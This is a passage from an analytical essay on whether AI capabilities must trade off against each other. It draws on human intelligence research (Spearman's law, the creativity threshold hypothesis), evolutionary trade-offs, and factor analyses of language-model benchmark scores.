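Zhao and colleagues likewise found that their successful and unsuccessful runs stayed in separate clusters under continuous measures. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the criteria for a jump can be too strict. One criterion requires the largest difference between models' scores to be 100 times the median step. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give a ratio of only 8.5, though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

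So a bend that remains when the measure changes should be taken seriously, but these bends are thresholds for gaining an ability, and gaining one late is different from losing one. They could still affect the premium. If a specialist suddenly learns a task at 100 units of compute and a generalist does so at 400, the premium is 4 at that point, but it may return to 1 once both have learned the task. Researchers would have to keep measuring the premium beyond that point to see whether the gap lasts.

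Scores can also be too high because a model has seen the questions before. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that training data from the internet may include the tests themselves, and that outsiders can't check this when developers keep the data secret. Suppose a model can solve 40% of unseen questions in both chemistry and law, but has memorised the answers to half of the chemistry test. It will score 70% in chemistry and 40% in law, and look like a chemistry specialist. Questions that have never been online would remove the difference.

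Finally, developers choose what to work on. If customers pay more for coding than for poetry, companies will spend more on coding, and their models will get better at it faster. Tests follow the same priorities. *General capability* reports that many of the new tests from 2024 onwards covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which were the new models' strengths. An uneven profile then reflects what people wanted. To show that it is a limit, someone would have to move effort to the neglected skill and find that the favoured one gets worse, and that this decline is smaller or absent in less capable systems.

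### What would count against the claim?

The strict form is easier to refute at any particular level. It is false at a proposed threshold if a more capable system beyond that threshold improves in every dimension on new, unsaturated tests. The weak form allows all-round improvement, so testing it requires measuring the premium. If the premium stayed flat or fell across the proposed threshold, with a fixed list of domains and several runs at each level, that would be strong evidence against the weak form. So would finding that correlations among equal-budget systems were no more negative above the threshold than below it.

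But no amount of data can exclude a threshold above the highest level tested. We would see premiums of 1, 1, 1, 1 if there were no threshold, and also if the next value were 4, so these measurements give only a lower bound on any threshold. In the toy model, systems with budgets up to 60 behave identically whether the shared core is useful up to 60, 61 or a million.

Measurements that show no threshold can still make one less likely within a given range. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a threshold somewhere in the next ten tenfold steps of compute, with each step equally likely to contain it. After four steps with no sign of one, the chance that the range contains a threshold should fall from 50% to 37.5%. How much further it falls depends on how far anyone can test, and on whether there was a good reason to expect a threshold at those levels. If someone claims only that a threshold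 exists "somewhere above us", measurements could confirm the claim but never refute it.

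## Do abilities come apart among the most able people and animals?

Psychologists have been looking for this kind of change in people since the 1920s. If the toy model described people, everyone below the threshold would be equally good at both skills, and only people above it could be better at one than the other. Human test scores look a little like this, in that abilities often correlate less strongly among more able people. But correlations can weaken even when abilities don't compete, and some tests make them appear to weaken when the abilities are just as closely related.

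### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

The British psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed the positive manifold in 1904, explained each test score as the sum of a general ability $g$, which helps with every test, and a specific ability $s$, which helps with only one:

$$\text{score} = \lambda g + s$$

A test's loading $\lambda$ is how strongly it depends on general ability. According to Tucker-Drob (2011), a general factor, $g$, accounts for about 40% of the differences between people on a varied set of tests, and broad abilities such as memory account for at least another 25%. If $g$ accounts for 40% of the variation in each of two tests, and the specific abilities are unrelated, the tests correlate at 0.4.

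Spearman later proposed that the correlations between tests shrink as ability rises, which he called the law of diminishing returns. He compared general ability to fuel and specific abilities to engines. Extra fuel helps an engine that is short of it a lot, but it helps a well-supplied engine less, and that engine's performance depends mostly on its quality. In his 1927 data, 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.78 among 22 children he labelled "defective" and 0.47 among 78 other children.

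Detterman and Daniel (1989) found a similar difference in much better data, the samples used to standardise two widely used IQ tests. They divided the people in these samples into five ability groups. The average correlation between subtests fell from about 0.7 in the lowest group (IQs below 78) to about 0.4 in the highest (above 122), according to Tucker-Drob (2009) in *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span*.

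Comparing groups like this can mislead, because correlations also shrink when the people in a group have similar scores. Deary and colleagues (1996) therefore built high- and low-ability groups with similar spreads of scores from 10,500 schoolchildren. The main component accounted for only about 2 percentage points more of the variation in the low group. But Kane, Oakland and Brand (2006) used the same method on 6,359 people and found a much larger difference, with 52% in the low group and 29% in the high group.

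Tucker-Drob avoided groups altogether. He analysed the scores of 6,273 people aged 4 to 101, chosen to represent the US population, on seven broad abilities. Leaving out the terms for age, he fitted a curve to each ability:

$$\text{ability} = \nu + \lambda_1 g + \lambda_2 g^2 + u$$

Here $\nu$ is a constant and $u$ is the part that general ability doesn't explain. If $\lambda_2$ is negative, each further step of general ability brings a smaller gain. The estimates of $\lambda_2$ were negative for all seven abilities among schoolchildren, students and other adults, although many of the individual estimates could have been due to chance. From the 7th to the 93rd percentile of general ability, the share of variation that $g$ accounts for fell by about 20 to 45 percentage points.

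His estimates for adults outside education also show how much each ability rises with one more standard deviation of general ability, starting from different levels:

| Ability | Gain at 1.5 standard deviations below average | Gain at the average | Gain at 1.5 above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 49 | 25 | 2 |
| Processing speed | 32 | 18 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 27 | 18 | 8 |
| Short-term memory | 23 | 18 | 13 |
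| Auditory processing | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Visual–spatial thinking | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Long-term retrieval | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Ten points are enough to raise someone's chance of solving a problem from 50% to 75%. The gains shrink but are all still positive at 1.5 standard deviations above average, a level that about 7% of people exceed. A curve of this shape has to turn down somewhere, and for knowledge it would do so at about 1.6 standard deviations above average. This downturn is largely a result of the equation Tucker-Drob chose, and he doesn't claim that very able people know less. The curve also bends by the same amount everywhere, so it can't be used to locate a threshold.

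The broadest review is *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017), a meta-analysis of 408 studies from 106 articles published over a century. On average, both the correlations and the loadings on $g$ fell as ability rose, and the effect stayed nearly constant over that period. However, *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* notes that only a little more than half of the studies directly confirmed the law, and reports a criticism that the meta-analysis left out recent studies with newer methods. (SLODR is the usual abbreviation for Spearman's law.) *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) tested British twins at 7, 9 and 10. The main component explained more variation in the low-ability group at every age, as the law predicts, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

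### Easy tests and bad days

Tests that are too easy can weaken correlations among able people, just as saturated tests can among AI models. In *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013) showed that this sort of artefact can easily produce results that look like the law, or its reverse. When they used a traditional method, support for the law was proportional to how skewed the tests were. This is a serious problem because most of the evidence for the law comes from traditional methods.

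Tucker-Drob had already tried to avoid distortion from easy tests by using a Rasch scale, which estimates ability from the difficulty of the problems a person can solve, instead of counting right answers. In his simulations, counting right answers produced a false law of diminishing returns on easy tests and the reverse on hard ones, while the Rasch scale removed most of the distortion. He also found no bunching at the top of the real scores, and got similar results from people within one standard deviation of the average, where the tests had plenty of suitable questions. His results are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of easy tests. But the Rasch scale assumes an S-shaped link between ability and success, much as Epoch's index does, so the size of the effect still depends partly on a choice of units.

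Artefacts can also come from the people taking the tests. Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic are unrelated in a group of 100 people, but ten of them have flu and lose 30 points on both tests. The bottom of the group now includes people who did badly on both, so the scores correlate there but hardly at all among the rest. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated disturbances such as illness, low motivation and trouble with the language of the test. The simulated disturbances produced the law's pattern and could also meet the newer statistical criteria for it.

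Two of those newer criteria are also difficult to satisfy together. In *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021) found in four public datasets that results on both criteria depend on whether people with higher average scores also have more uneven scores. This association makes one criterion more likely to support the law and the other less likely to. The law probably holds for many test batteries, but nobody yet knows how much of it reflects the way minds work.

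### Is there a breakpoint for creativity?

Spearman's law describes a gradual change, but researchers have also looked for a sharp one in the relationship between intelligence and creativity. According to the *threshold hypothesis*, more intelligent people tend to be more creative up to an IQ of about 120, but above that, extra intelligence makes little or no difference. To measure creative potential, psychologists usually ask people to think of unusual uses for an everyday object, such as an umbrella, and count the ideas or rate their originality.

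Older studies split people at an IQ of 120 and compared the correlations between intelligence and creativity on each side, which assumes that the threshold is at 120. Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (2013), in *The relationship between intelligence and creativity*, instead estimated the threshold from data on 297 adults, using segmented regression. This method fits a separate slope on each side of a breakpoint, finds the breakpoint that best fits the data, and tests whether the slope really changes there.

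The breakpoint depended on how creativity was measured. It was at an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas, 100 for their originality and 120 for producing many original ideas. There was no breakpoint for the creative achievements people reported in their own lives. The breakpoints therefore seem to reflect the tasks more than a level of intelligence at which minds change. A modest amount of intelligence may be enough to list uses for an umbrella, while harder tasks benefit from intelligence up to a higher level.

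In *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) tested samples of 456 and 438 people with three methods. They found no breakpoint in the relation between intelligence and creativity with any of them, and recommended abandoning the hypothesis. Only 47 people in the first sample and 43 in the second had IQs above 120, so the study could have missed a change above that level. But two earlier studies that deliberately included many gifted students also found no threshold. Weiss and colleagues add that J. P. Guilford, the psychologist usually credited with the idea, rejected it himself after plotting the data.

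The largest of these studies partly supports it. Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, tested 9,358 students aged 6 to 20 in a Hong Kong enrichment programme. They found no significant change at IQ 120 in how steeply the number of ideas rose with IQ, but they found a breakpoint at about 102. Ten more IQ points went with about one more idea below that point and about 0.3 more above it. The average student had nearly 12 ideas.

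A resampling test favoured a break, and repeated samples put it between 97 and 104. But the bent line fit better than a straight one by only about 2 points on a standard measure that penalises complexity, and Chiang and colleagues treat 6 to 10 points as strong evidence. The average IQ was about 120, so perhaps a tenth of the students were below the breakpoint. The breakpoint also fell with age, from about 110 in children under 10 to about 95 in the oldest students. Studies elsewhere put it at 100 in the United Arab Emirates, 109 in China and 128 in Russia. If the relationship changed at a fixed level, these estimates should be closer together.

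Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016), in *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, found more consistent support for a different claim in eight studies with 12,255 people. Intelligence seems to be necessary but not sufficient for high creativity, so people with low scores are rarely very creative, while people with high scores may or may not be. Able people could therefore have very uneven profiles, but neither this claim nor the threshold hypothesis implies that anyone has to give up intelligence to become creative. The threshold hypothesis says only that extra intelligence stops helping past some point.

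### Why evolution hasn't made people smarter

A better argument that gains in ability require sacrifices comes from evolutionary biology. If a small genetic change could improve memory without harming anything else, natural selection should have spread it long ago. The improvements still available to us therefore probably have drawbacks, either for the same task or for something else.

Attention is a good example of a drawback within a task. Suppose someone is naming as many animals as possible. They think of a group, such as pets, name animals from it for $t$ seconds, and then spend 5 seconds thinking of another group. If each group yields up to four animals, and these come more slowly as the group runs out, the number named per second might be

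$$R(t) = \frac{4\,(1 - e^{-0.6t})}{t + 5}$$

A person who spends 1 second on each group of animals names about 18 animals a minute. Spending 3 seconds on each group gives 25, which is close to the best possible, but spending 10 gives only 16, because the person has run out of animals to name in that group for most of that time. A drug that lengthened concentration would therefore help a distractible person but harm someone who already concentrated for the right length of time.

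Real drugs sometimes have this effect. Randall, Shneerson and File (2005) found that modafinil, which people take to stay alert, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. Farah and colleagues (2009) found that amphetamines helped weaker performers at a word-association task and made stronger performers worse. This resembles a threshold, but persisting and switching conflict only while everything else is fixed. If the person naming animals could switch groups in 2 seconds instead of 5, they would name 40 animals a minute without changing how long they concentrated.

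Drawbacks in other abilities are harder to demonstrate. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man, Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits, but who found faces hard to remember because their expressions kept changing. Perhaps he stored so much detail that he couldn't pick out what stayed the same. But this is one unusual person, and his difficulty with faces may have had another cause.

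The evolutionary argument implies that a better mind would hinder survival or reproduction in some way, but not necessarily by weakening another mental ability. A change that improved both memory and reasoning might still fail to spread because it used too much energy or made birth more dangerous.

### Reading trade-offs from the shape of the data

Shoval and colleagues (2012), in *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space*, found a way to infer trade-offs from animals' traits without measuring how well the animals perform. For three tasks, the reasoning is as follows:

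1. Plot each species as a point according to its traits, such as body mass and lifespan.
2. Assume that each task has one ideal combination of traits, its *archetype*, and that a species does worse at the task the further it is from that point.
3. Draw a triangle with the three archetypes at its corners. A species outside the triangle could move to the nearest point on its edge and get closer to all three archetypes at once, so natural selection should push it there.
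4. A species inside the triangle can't get closer to one archetype without moving away from another. If real species fill a triangle, they may therefore be trading off three tasks, and the species near the corners give clues to what the tasks are.

With two tasks, the triangle becomes a line. Running fast and overpowering large prey might be at opposite ends of such a line. *Learning Extremal Representations with Deep Archetypal Analysis* gives the cheetah and the lion as examples. Sheftel and colleagues relaxed the assumption about distance and found that, except in extreme cases, the shapes remain but with slightly curved edges.

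Szekely, Korem and colleagues (2015), in *The Mass-Longevity Triangle*, applied the method to 2,105 warm-blooded species. Plotted by body mass and lifespan on logarithmic scales, the species roughly formed a triangle, with bats, shrews and whales near the corners and generalists in the middle. The shape is consistent with a trade-off but doesn't prove one, because mass and lifespan may be linked for other reasons and the researchers have to infer the tasks from the animals at the corners. The triangle also doesn't show how much performance a generalist loses, since performance might decline very slowly with distance from a corner.

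These are also trade-offs between ways of living, with no sign of a threshold of intelligence. A similar triangle appears in the movements of a tiny worm with about 300 neurons. *The Geometry of Locomotive Behavioral States in C. elegans* suggests that each worm can mix three extreme patterns of movement in any proportions. So the animal can move around the triangle as circumstances change, much as software might switch between modules.

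### What carries over to machines?

Human test scores give little support to the idea that very able systems must sacrifice one ability for another. Detterman and Daniel found a correlation of about 0.4 in the top group, so people who did better on one test still tended to do better on the others. In Spearman's equation, abilities become less correlated as $\lambda$ shrinks, but no term lowers one ability when another rises. Even if $\lambda$ fell to zero, the correlation would be zero rather than negative.

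Abilities can trade off against each other and still correlate positively if people differ in their overall resources. Comparing people with equal resources would reveal the trade-off, but psychologists can't easily do this because they usually estimate a person's general ability from the same tests whose correlations they want to explain. Among people with the same total score on two tests, anyone who does better on one must do worse on the other, even if the abilities are unrelated. AI researchers have an advantage because they can measure a model's training compute without looking at its test scores.

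People also face limits that software doesn't share, including the biological ones that Kaura describes and the length of a working life. If a skill takes 10,000 hours to master and someone practises for 2,000 hours a year, they can master eight such skills in a 40-year career. Because a person can't add a second career, a weak trade-off can look like a strict one. Developers can train a model on many subjects in parallel and copy the result, although the compute they use on one subject may still be unavailable for another.

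A breakpoint in IQ would not translate into a level of machine intelligence, because IQ measures a person's position relative to other people, not an amount of ability. An IQ of 120 is 1.33 standard deviations above the average. Even if abilities did become less correlated at exactly that point, the cause might be something about human brains or schooling that a machine could lack while outscoring everyone on the same tests.

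## What do the test scores of AI models show?

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 tests rank the leading models (it also gives the number as 15) and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. A model's rank on one test therefore predicts its rank on a different kind of test almost as well as its rank on another test of the same kind.

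This is the positive manifold again, and researchers have looked for a general factor behind it, as psychologists did with people. Most find a very strong one. But at least one researcher argues that the factor has been weakening since 2024, as it might if the best models had reached a threshold beyond which they must specialise.

### How much can one number explain?

Many of these studies use *principal component analysis*, which replaces a large table of scores with a few summary scores:

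1. Put every test on the same scale, so that each score shows how far a model is from the average.
2. Find the weights that make the weighted sum of the scores vary as much as possible from model to model. This sum is the first component.
3. Find another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that varies as much as possible. This is the second component. Continue until no variation is left.

If two tests correlate at 0.8, the first component is in effect a model's average score, and it accounts for 90% of the variation. The second is the difference between the two scores, and it accounts for the other 10%. More generally, if $K$ tests all correlate at the same positive value $r$, the first component's share is

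$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Even if four tests are unrelated, the first component still accounts for 25% of the variance. A general factor also needs positive weights on every test. If two tests correlated at −1, a single component would account for all the variance, but its weight would be positive for one test and negative for the other, so it would describe a pure trade-off.

The first large study, by Ilić and Gignac (2024), covered 591 models that are now several generations old. One factor accounted for about 66% of the variation on 12 tests. More recent studies give higher figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 tests. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026 and counted a model separately at each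 reasoning setting. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation among the 96 entries with scores on all 12 tests. Creativity seems to follow the same pattern. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation among 83 models in six creative domains, and leaving out one domain hardly changed the result.

These shares are much higher than the roughly 40% that psychologists find in people, but models differ from one another far more than people do. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart have different scores on almost any task. This raises the correlations even between tests that rank current models differently, much as unequal budgets do in the acquisition and allocation model.

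Researchers have tried to remove this effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, predicted each model's scores on 19 reasoning tasks from its number of parameters, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and some correlations became slightly negative. Zhu adjusted for release date instead, because companies rarely publish the size of their leading models. In an analysis that allowed for three factors, the first factor's share of the shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is very uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Among 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for both date and compute lowered the share by only 9.3 points.

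These are rough versions of the equal-budget comparison. Kearns's average of 0.48 is far above the negative average that skills sharing a fixed budget would produce, but models of the same size still differ in the quality of their data and training, which could hide some competition between skills.

The number of factors also depends on the method. According to Zhu, one earlier study found three factors in 29 models and another found eight in 60. Zhu's own rule kept only one, so he tested whether adding more improved predictions. He held back each of four tests that imitate paid professional work and predicted its scores from the remaining tests. A simple average of those tests accounted for 77% of the variation in the held-back scores, and three factors accounted for slightly more, 81%. The improvement disappeared when he used another family of prediction methods.

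### What the usual tests leave out

The *ADELE technical blog* objects that such studies rely on narrow sets of tests. It also argues that one to three underlying abilities are hard to reconcile with how uneven language models are. The first objection is good, but the second overlooks that a component describes differences *between* models, so a strong general factor can exist alongside a strange set of weaknesses. If every model scored about 95% in algebra and 10% at reading clocks, all the profiles would be very uneven, but the unevenness would add nothing to the variation between models.

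Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology to look for abilities that the usual tests miss. Average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard ones. But scores on one of the three, a set of visual puzzles called Raven's matrices, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average. In another, models had to find hidden tokens without reopening boxes they had already searched. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on this test with images alone and 0.99 with images and text. With so few models, the correlations are imprecise, but they suggest that the general factor is partly a result of which tests researchers usually choose.

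### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that remains after the first component. It uses the 39 tests behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, limited to tests created since 2023. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and every test had a positive weight on it. The second was only about as large as random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise.

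The second component has positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer, does office work or builds a virtual factory, and negative weights on tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The author showed this list to a colleague, who said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

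The method would produce negative weights whether or not there were a trade-off between using computers and doing mathematics, because if the first component has only positive weights, the second must have some of each sign. A model scores high on the second component if it is better at office work than at mathematics, relative to its overall level. For example, a model whose scores rose from 50 to 80 in office work and from 50 to 60 in mathematics would become more "Claude-y" while getting better at both.

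Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern by a different method. They gave each of 179 models a single ability $C$ and each of 38 tests a difficulty $D$, and assumed that

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha\,(C - D))$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ sets how steep it is for each test. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. They then looked for scores that the formula got wrong. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies were aiming at different things.

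Specialisation also shows up within a single coding test. *BenchScope* (2026) finds that the second component of scores on BigCodeBench separates models specialised for code from general ones. When one model of each kind is compared, this component correctly identifies the specialist 94% of the time. But it accounts for only 3.8% of the variation in scores, so specialisation, though easy to detect, matters much less than overall ability.

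### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would explain why one component accounts for so much of the variation in scores. In a *deep* world, a single underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a *contingent* world, each ability needs separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for each improvement.

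The history of AI contains examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and later beat specialised systems at many language tasks. In the toy model, the deep world is one where all spending goes into the shared core, and the contingent world is one where it all goes on private training without interference. The strict form is false in both worlds, since nothing a developer does for one skill damages another.

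Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, since developers would need less of that data in a deep world. But they might also buy it because training on it improves other skills.

Epoch AI suggests giving models an unusual test that nobody has trained them for. In a deep world, the models with the highest general scores should also do best on this test, whereas in a contingent world the ranking should have little to do with general ability. Outsiders can't tell which tests are unusual, because they don't know what is in the training data. Tests on which the leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make the contingent world look more likely than it is. Raven's matrices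 in image form are one candidate. Their correlation of 0.09 supports the contingent world, but the correlation of 0.86 for all three tests together supports the deep one.

A more direct test is to train a model on one skill and measure how its other skills change. They should improve in a deep world and stay the same in a contingent one. If they got worse, neither description would be right. Correlations between the scores of finished models can't replace this experiment, because scores would rise together in both worlds.

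If there were a threshold, developers could improve all of a model's skills together at first, but would later have to pay to improve each one separately. So it matters whether the general factor, the tendency of models that do well on one test to do well on others, is getting weaker as models improve.

### Is generality declining?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the general factor in AI models, which he calls G, rose and then fell. He collected scores on 14 tests for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though 58% of the possible scores are missing. To follow G over time, he took the 22 models with scores on four older tests and divided them into four periods. The tests were MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

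| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to companies all training larger models in much the same way, and the decline to greater variety, including mixture-of-experts models, models trained for code, and models that reason at length before answering. In the last period, he sees signs of a second factor that separates deep reasoning from broad recall.

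The decline nearly disappears when Krakauer pools the periods. As he added models in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. He argues that the older models in the pool conceal the change. He has a point, but splitting the models by period creates the opposite problem, because models from the same few months may differ too little in general ability for it to show in their scores.

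To see how much this matters, suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a test-specific part that always has a standard deviation of 1. If general ability has a standard deviation of $s$, two tests correlate at

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 1}$$

When $s$ is 3, 1.65 and 0.87, the correlations are 0.90, 0.73 and 0.43, the same as Krakauer's last three averages. The correlations in this example fall because the models become more alike in general ability, as they might if several companies caught up with one another, and not because any model becomes more specialised.

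Saturation pushes the correlations in the same direction. Krakauer says that a test stops separating models once they score above 90%, and he estimates that the best scores on MMLU level off at 94%. When he ran the comparison with a fifth test, GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the first component fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He regards this as a real divergence, because models released within a few months of each other can't differ much in age. But the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for the better models to stand out, and removing the effect of age doesn't correct for that.

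The last period has only four models, and almost any result is possible with so few. If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation between two unrelated tests in a sample of four is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The first component of four unrelated tests would account for around 60% of the variation on average, compared with 25% in a very large sample. The 64% is therefore compatible with no general factor or one as strong as before.

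Krakauer calls conclusions from such small samples provisional. He checked his components with a permutation test, which shuffles each test's scores among the models 10,000 times and keeps a component only if it is larger than 95% of those in the shuffled data. In all seven datasets he tried, the first component passed and the second failed. He couldn't run the test on the last period because there were too few models, so he describes the second factor there only as an observation.

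### Trade-offs beneath the general factor

Krakauer also makes a claim closer to the strict form. He took the 19 models with scores on all five tests, subtracted the first component, and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain in one ability at the expense of another.

But the subtraction would produce that average by itself. His first component weights the five tests almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average, which leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for every model. Their average correlation must then be about −0.25, as it would be for five skills that share a fixed budget, whether or not the abilities compete.

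The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. Krakauer interprets this as a division between reasoning and carrying out procedures, but it may instead be one between hard and easy tests. For example, if three models scored 50, 90 and 95 on an easy test and 10, 30 and 70 on a hard one, the second would look like a specialist in easy problems and the third like a specialist in hard ones, even though each model was better than the last at both.

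Krakauer's own figures support this reading. When he removed only the trend over time, all ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. Even GSM8K (school arithmetic) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science) correlated at 0.47, so among models of a similar age, those that were better at one tended to be better at the other, rather than worse.

The larger studies from 2026 include newer models and find no collapse in the general factor. Zhu's rule still kept a single factor after he adjusted for release date. But neither Zhu nor Haznitrama and colleagues compared successive periods, so they haven't tested Krakauer's claim directly. A decline among only the very best models might not show up in samples that include many weaker ones.

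*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) predicts that the correlation between SWE-bench and GPQA scores will stay above 0.5 in any group of more than 30 leading models until at least May 2027. A drop well below 0.5 would make Krakauer's case much stronger, provided the tests were unsaturated and the models were no closer together in overall ability.

### Who leads on what?

Among the newest models, different ones lead on different tests. In the table that OpenAI published in September 2026, its GPT-6 Astra leads on some tests but trails Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, when models can use tools. Astra may not have given up anything to lead elsewhere, because split leads are likely even without such trade-offs. If five equally capable models had unrelated strengths on three tests, a single model would lead on all three only 4% of the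 time.

The size of a lead also matters. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* compares the five models with the highest SWE-bench scores. Those scores were within 1.3 percentage points of each other, so the ranking could easily change if someone ran the test again. The same models differed more on other tests, with scores spanning 9.1 points on GPQA and 26.4 on Humanity's Last Exam.

A 2026 extension of Epoch's index replaces its single scale with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks such as software projects, and older question-answering tests. One reason for the change was that different tasks are hard for people and for models. Most people do nearly perfectly on some abstract puzzles and little better than chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can rank both people and models correctly.

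On the four-scale index, the leading models score above every human group in science, including committees of experts. On practical tasks, they roughly match a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they have probably passed the average person but are still behind human experts. Progress on these three scales showed no sign of slowing in recent data. The newest models have no scores on the tests that best define the fourth scale, so their position on it is mostly guesswork.

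Only 6% of the possible scores were available. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of scales. The runs agreed only after the developers assumed that more expert groups of people do at least as well as less expert ones, and that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The four scales predict missing scores much better than a single scale does, but this doesn't show that the scales compete, because a model can improve on all four.

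### Has any ability fallen?

If the strict form of the claim were true of the leading models, some abilities should have declined from one model to the next. None of these analyses establishes that any did, and Hendrycks and colleagues found no declines between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

However, the most common ways of showing progress are badly suited to finding a decline. Krakauer reports that the best performance on every major test rose steadily from 2020 to 2025, but his curves show the highest score so far, which can't go down. If a company's new model did worse than its old one, the curve would stay flat. The four-scale index can show a decline, but small declines are harder to see because it is built on the assumption that new models improve.

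A lower score can also come from variation between runs rather than a real decline. Haznitrama and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro three times on the easier image version of the hidden-token test. The average score was 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so one run could score far below another.

A model's score also depends on its settings. Haznitrama and colleagues found that four models did better on multiple-choice questions in a text version of Raven's matrices with step-by-step reasoning switched off, apparently because long reasoning made the models more likely to be misled by the wrong options. A company that made such reasoning the default could therefore lower its model's score without removing any ability.

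The evidence would be convincing if a newer model repeatedly scored lower than an older one from the same family on an unsaturated test, with each model at its best setting. Even this would show only that the newer model is worse at something, not that it had to get worse at it to improve at something else.

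## Does training an AI model for one skill cost it others?

Training a model for one skill often weakens others, but developers can usually reduce the damage. When researchers train a model on several kinds of data from the start, the performance lost by combining them tends to shrink as the model gets larger. That loss would have to grow if systems had to specialise beyond some level of intelligence. When researchers add a skill to an existing model, the damage to its other skills seems to depend more on the training method than on the model's size.

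### How skills compete inside a model

A model can store a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* using random data. Such data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and estimated that models in the GPT family hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters can hold about 450 megabytes.

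Other estimates are lower. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li put the figure at about 2 bits for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits in its own family of models. But capacity rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so this limit looks like a trade-off at every model size rather than a threshold. Once a model is full, storing a new fact takes up room that another fact could have used.

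Learning a skill needn't use much of a model's storage, because a rule for adding numbers takes far less room than a long list of sums. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised examples until their storage was full, then began to rely more on general patterns and less on individual examples. A shortage of storage can therefore lead a model to learn patterns that many tasks share.

Improving one skill can also worsen another when the two require different values of the same parameters. Suppose a single parameter $w$ serves two tasks, with an error of $(w-1)^2$ on task A and $(w+1)^2$ on task B. The best value is 1 for A and −1 for B. If the model is trained on both tasks together, updates for A raise $w$ and updates for B lower it, so it settles at 0, with an error of 1 on each task. With a second parameter, the model could use a separate value for each task and reduce both errors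 to zero.

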